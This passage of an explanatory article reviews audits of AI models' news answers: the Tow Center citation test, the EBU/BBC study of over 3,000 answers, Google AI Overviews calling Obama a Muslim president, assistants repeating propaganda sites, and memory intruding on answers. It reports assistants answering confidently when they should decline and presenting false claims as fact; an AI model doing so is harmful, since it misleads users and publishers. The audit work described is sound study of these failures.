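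Some publishers had blocked the tools' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, so a tool couldn't always have found the article. It should then have declined to answer. Blocking can't explain all of the failures, since ChatGPT identified only one of ten articles from the San Francisco Chronicle, which allowed its crawler. Copilot declined more questions than it answered, even though none of the publishers blocked its crawler. The tools sometimes linked to a copy on a site such as Yahoo News instead of the original, which matters to the publisher, but a reader could still check the quotation against the copy.

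The Tow Center ran each query once, and few people use an assistant to trace an excerpt to its source. The test is good evidence that these tools answered when they should have declined, but it provides little information about how often an ordinary answer about the news is wrong.

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested assistants on more typical questions. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries used 14 languages to ask ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity about current affairs. They evaluated more than 3,000 answers in June and July 2025.

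| Problem | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Any problem, including minor ones | 81% |
| At least one significant problem | 45% |
| Significant problem with sources | 31% |
| Major problem with accuracy | 20% |

The 45% figure is the share of answers with a significant problem of any kind, not the share that were false. Most of these problems concerned sources, such as a missing citation or a claim attributed to the wrong broadcaster. Accuracy problems, which included outdated information as well as invented details, affected 20% of answers.

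Gemini also raised the average considerably. According to *Study*, an article in The Sofia Globe, 76% of Gemini's answers had a significant problem of some kind. If each assistant gave a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35%. The EBU and BBC report that 72% of Gemini's answers had a significant sourcing problem, compared with less than 25% for every other assistant.

The study followed up an earlier one by the BBC alone, and the results suggest some improvement. ASIS International, an association for security professionals, reports that significant problems in answers to questions about BBC news fell from 51% to 37%. Comparing 51% with the international figure of 45% would understate the change, because the 45% covers many other broadcasters. The assessors worked for organisations whose reporting the assistants use, and the broadcasters are pressing regulators to act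 on the findings. The assessors' judgments could still be right, but graders without a stake in the outcome might have called fewer of the problems significant. EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to repeat the research regularly, which would help separate lasting problems from faults in a particular version of an assistant.

### A question in a title that became a fact

In May 2024, soon after Google began showing AI-written summaries called AI Overviews above its US search results, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell asked Google how many Muslim presidents the United States has had. The summary listed one, Barack Hussein Obama, who is a Christian. It drew on a chapter titled "Barack Hussein Obama: America's First Muslim President?" in an academic book.

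The chapter was a good match by the usual standards of search because its title contains "Muslim", "President" and the name of the country. A page saying that no US president has been Muslim would answer the question better, but people seldom write pages about things that never happened, while many have written about the false rumour. The question also assumed that at least one US president had been Muslim.

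The model then turned the title's question into a statement. A program that checked only that the link worked and the page was on the right subject would have passed the answer. Checking whether the source supported the answer should have caught the error, because asking whether Obama was the first Muslim president doesn't assert that he was.

Outsiders can't tell where the system failed. If the model received only the title, the system gave it too little text, and the model should have declined to answer. If it received the chapter's discussion, it misread the evidence. A closed-book test of the same model would have shown whether retrieval replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, but users of AI Overviews can't run one.

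### Propaganda among the sources

Auditors have found that assistants with web search sometimes retrieve deliberately false pages from propaganda sites, including sites that pose as independent news outlets, and repeat their claims as fact. An assistant may also cite such a site while explaining that its story is false, so counting links to these sites overstates how often assistants repeat the propaganda as fact.

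Reported rates vary a lot, partly because auditors ask different questions. Some ask about false stories known to be circulating, which tests how the assistant handles an attack but doesn't measure how often users encounter one. Others ask neutral questions about a war or an election. The risk is probably greatest for obscure stories that reliable outlets haven't covered, because the search then has little else to return. Recent events are particularly risky because the model's training data doesn't cover them, and publishing one story on many sites could increase the risk further.

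### Memory features that intrude

Assistants that remember past conversations can add irrelevant personal facts to their answers. In May 2025, the programmer Simon Willison asked ChatGPT to edit a photo to put a dog in a pelican costume. The new picture included a sign reading "Half Moon Bay", a town Willison had mentioned in earlier chats. ChatGPT had recalled the detail correctly, but the town had nothing to do with the request.

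Public evidence of this problem in real products is mostly anecdotal. Complaints like Willison's show that it happens but not how often, and people rarely report the times when a remembered fact was useful or made no difference. Tests with simulated histories, such as the antique maps test, provide clearer examples but don't measure how often the problem occurs in ChatGPT or Claude.

Measuring how often an assistant brings up personal details where they don't belong would be simpler than most audits, because users can often turn memory off. An auditor could ask the same few hundred questions with memory on and off, and have graders who don't know the setting mark each personal detail as useful, harmless or out of place. The questions would have to include many for which the user's history is irrelevant, since out-of-place details would not show up if every question needed memory.
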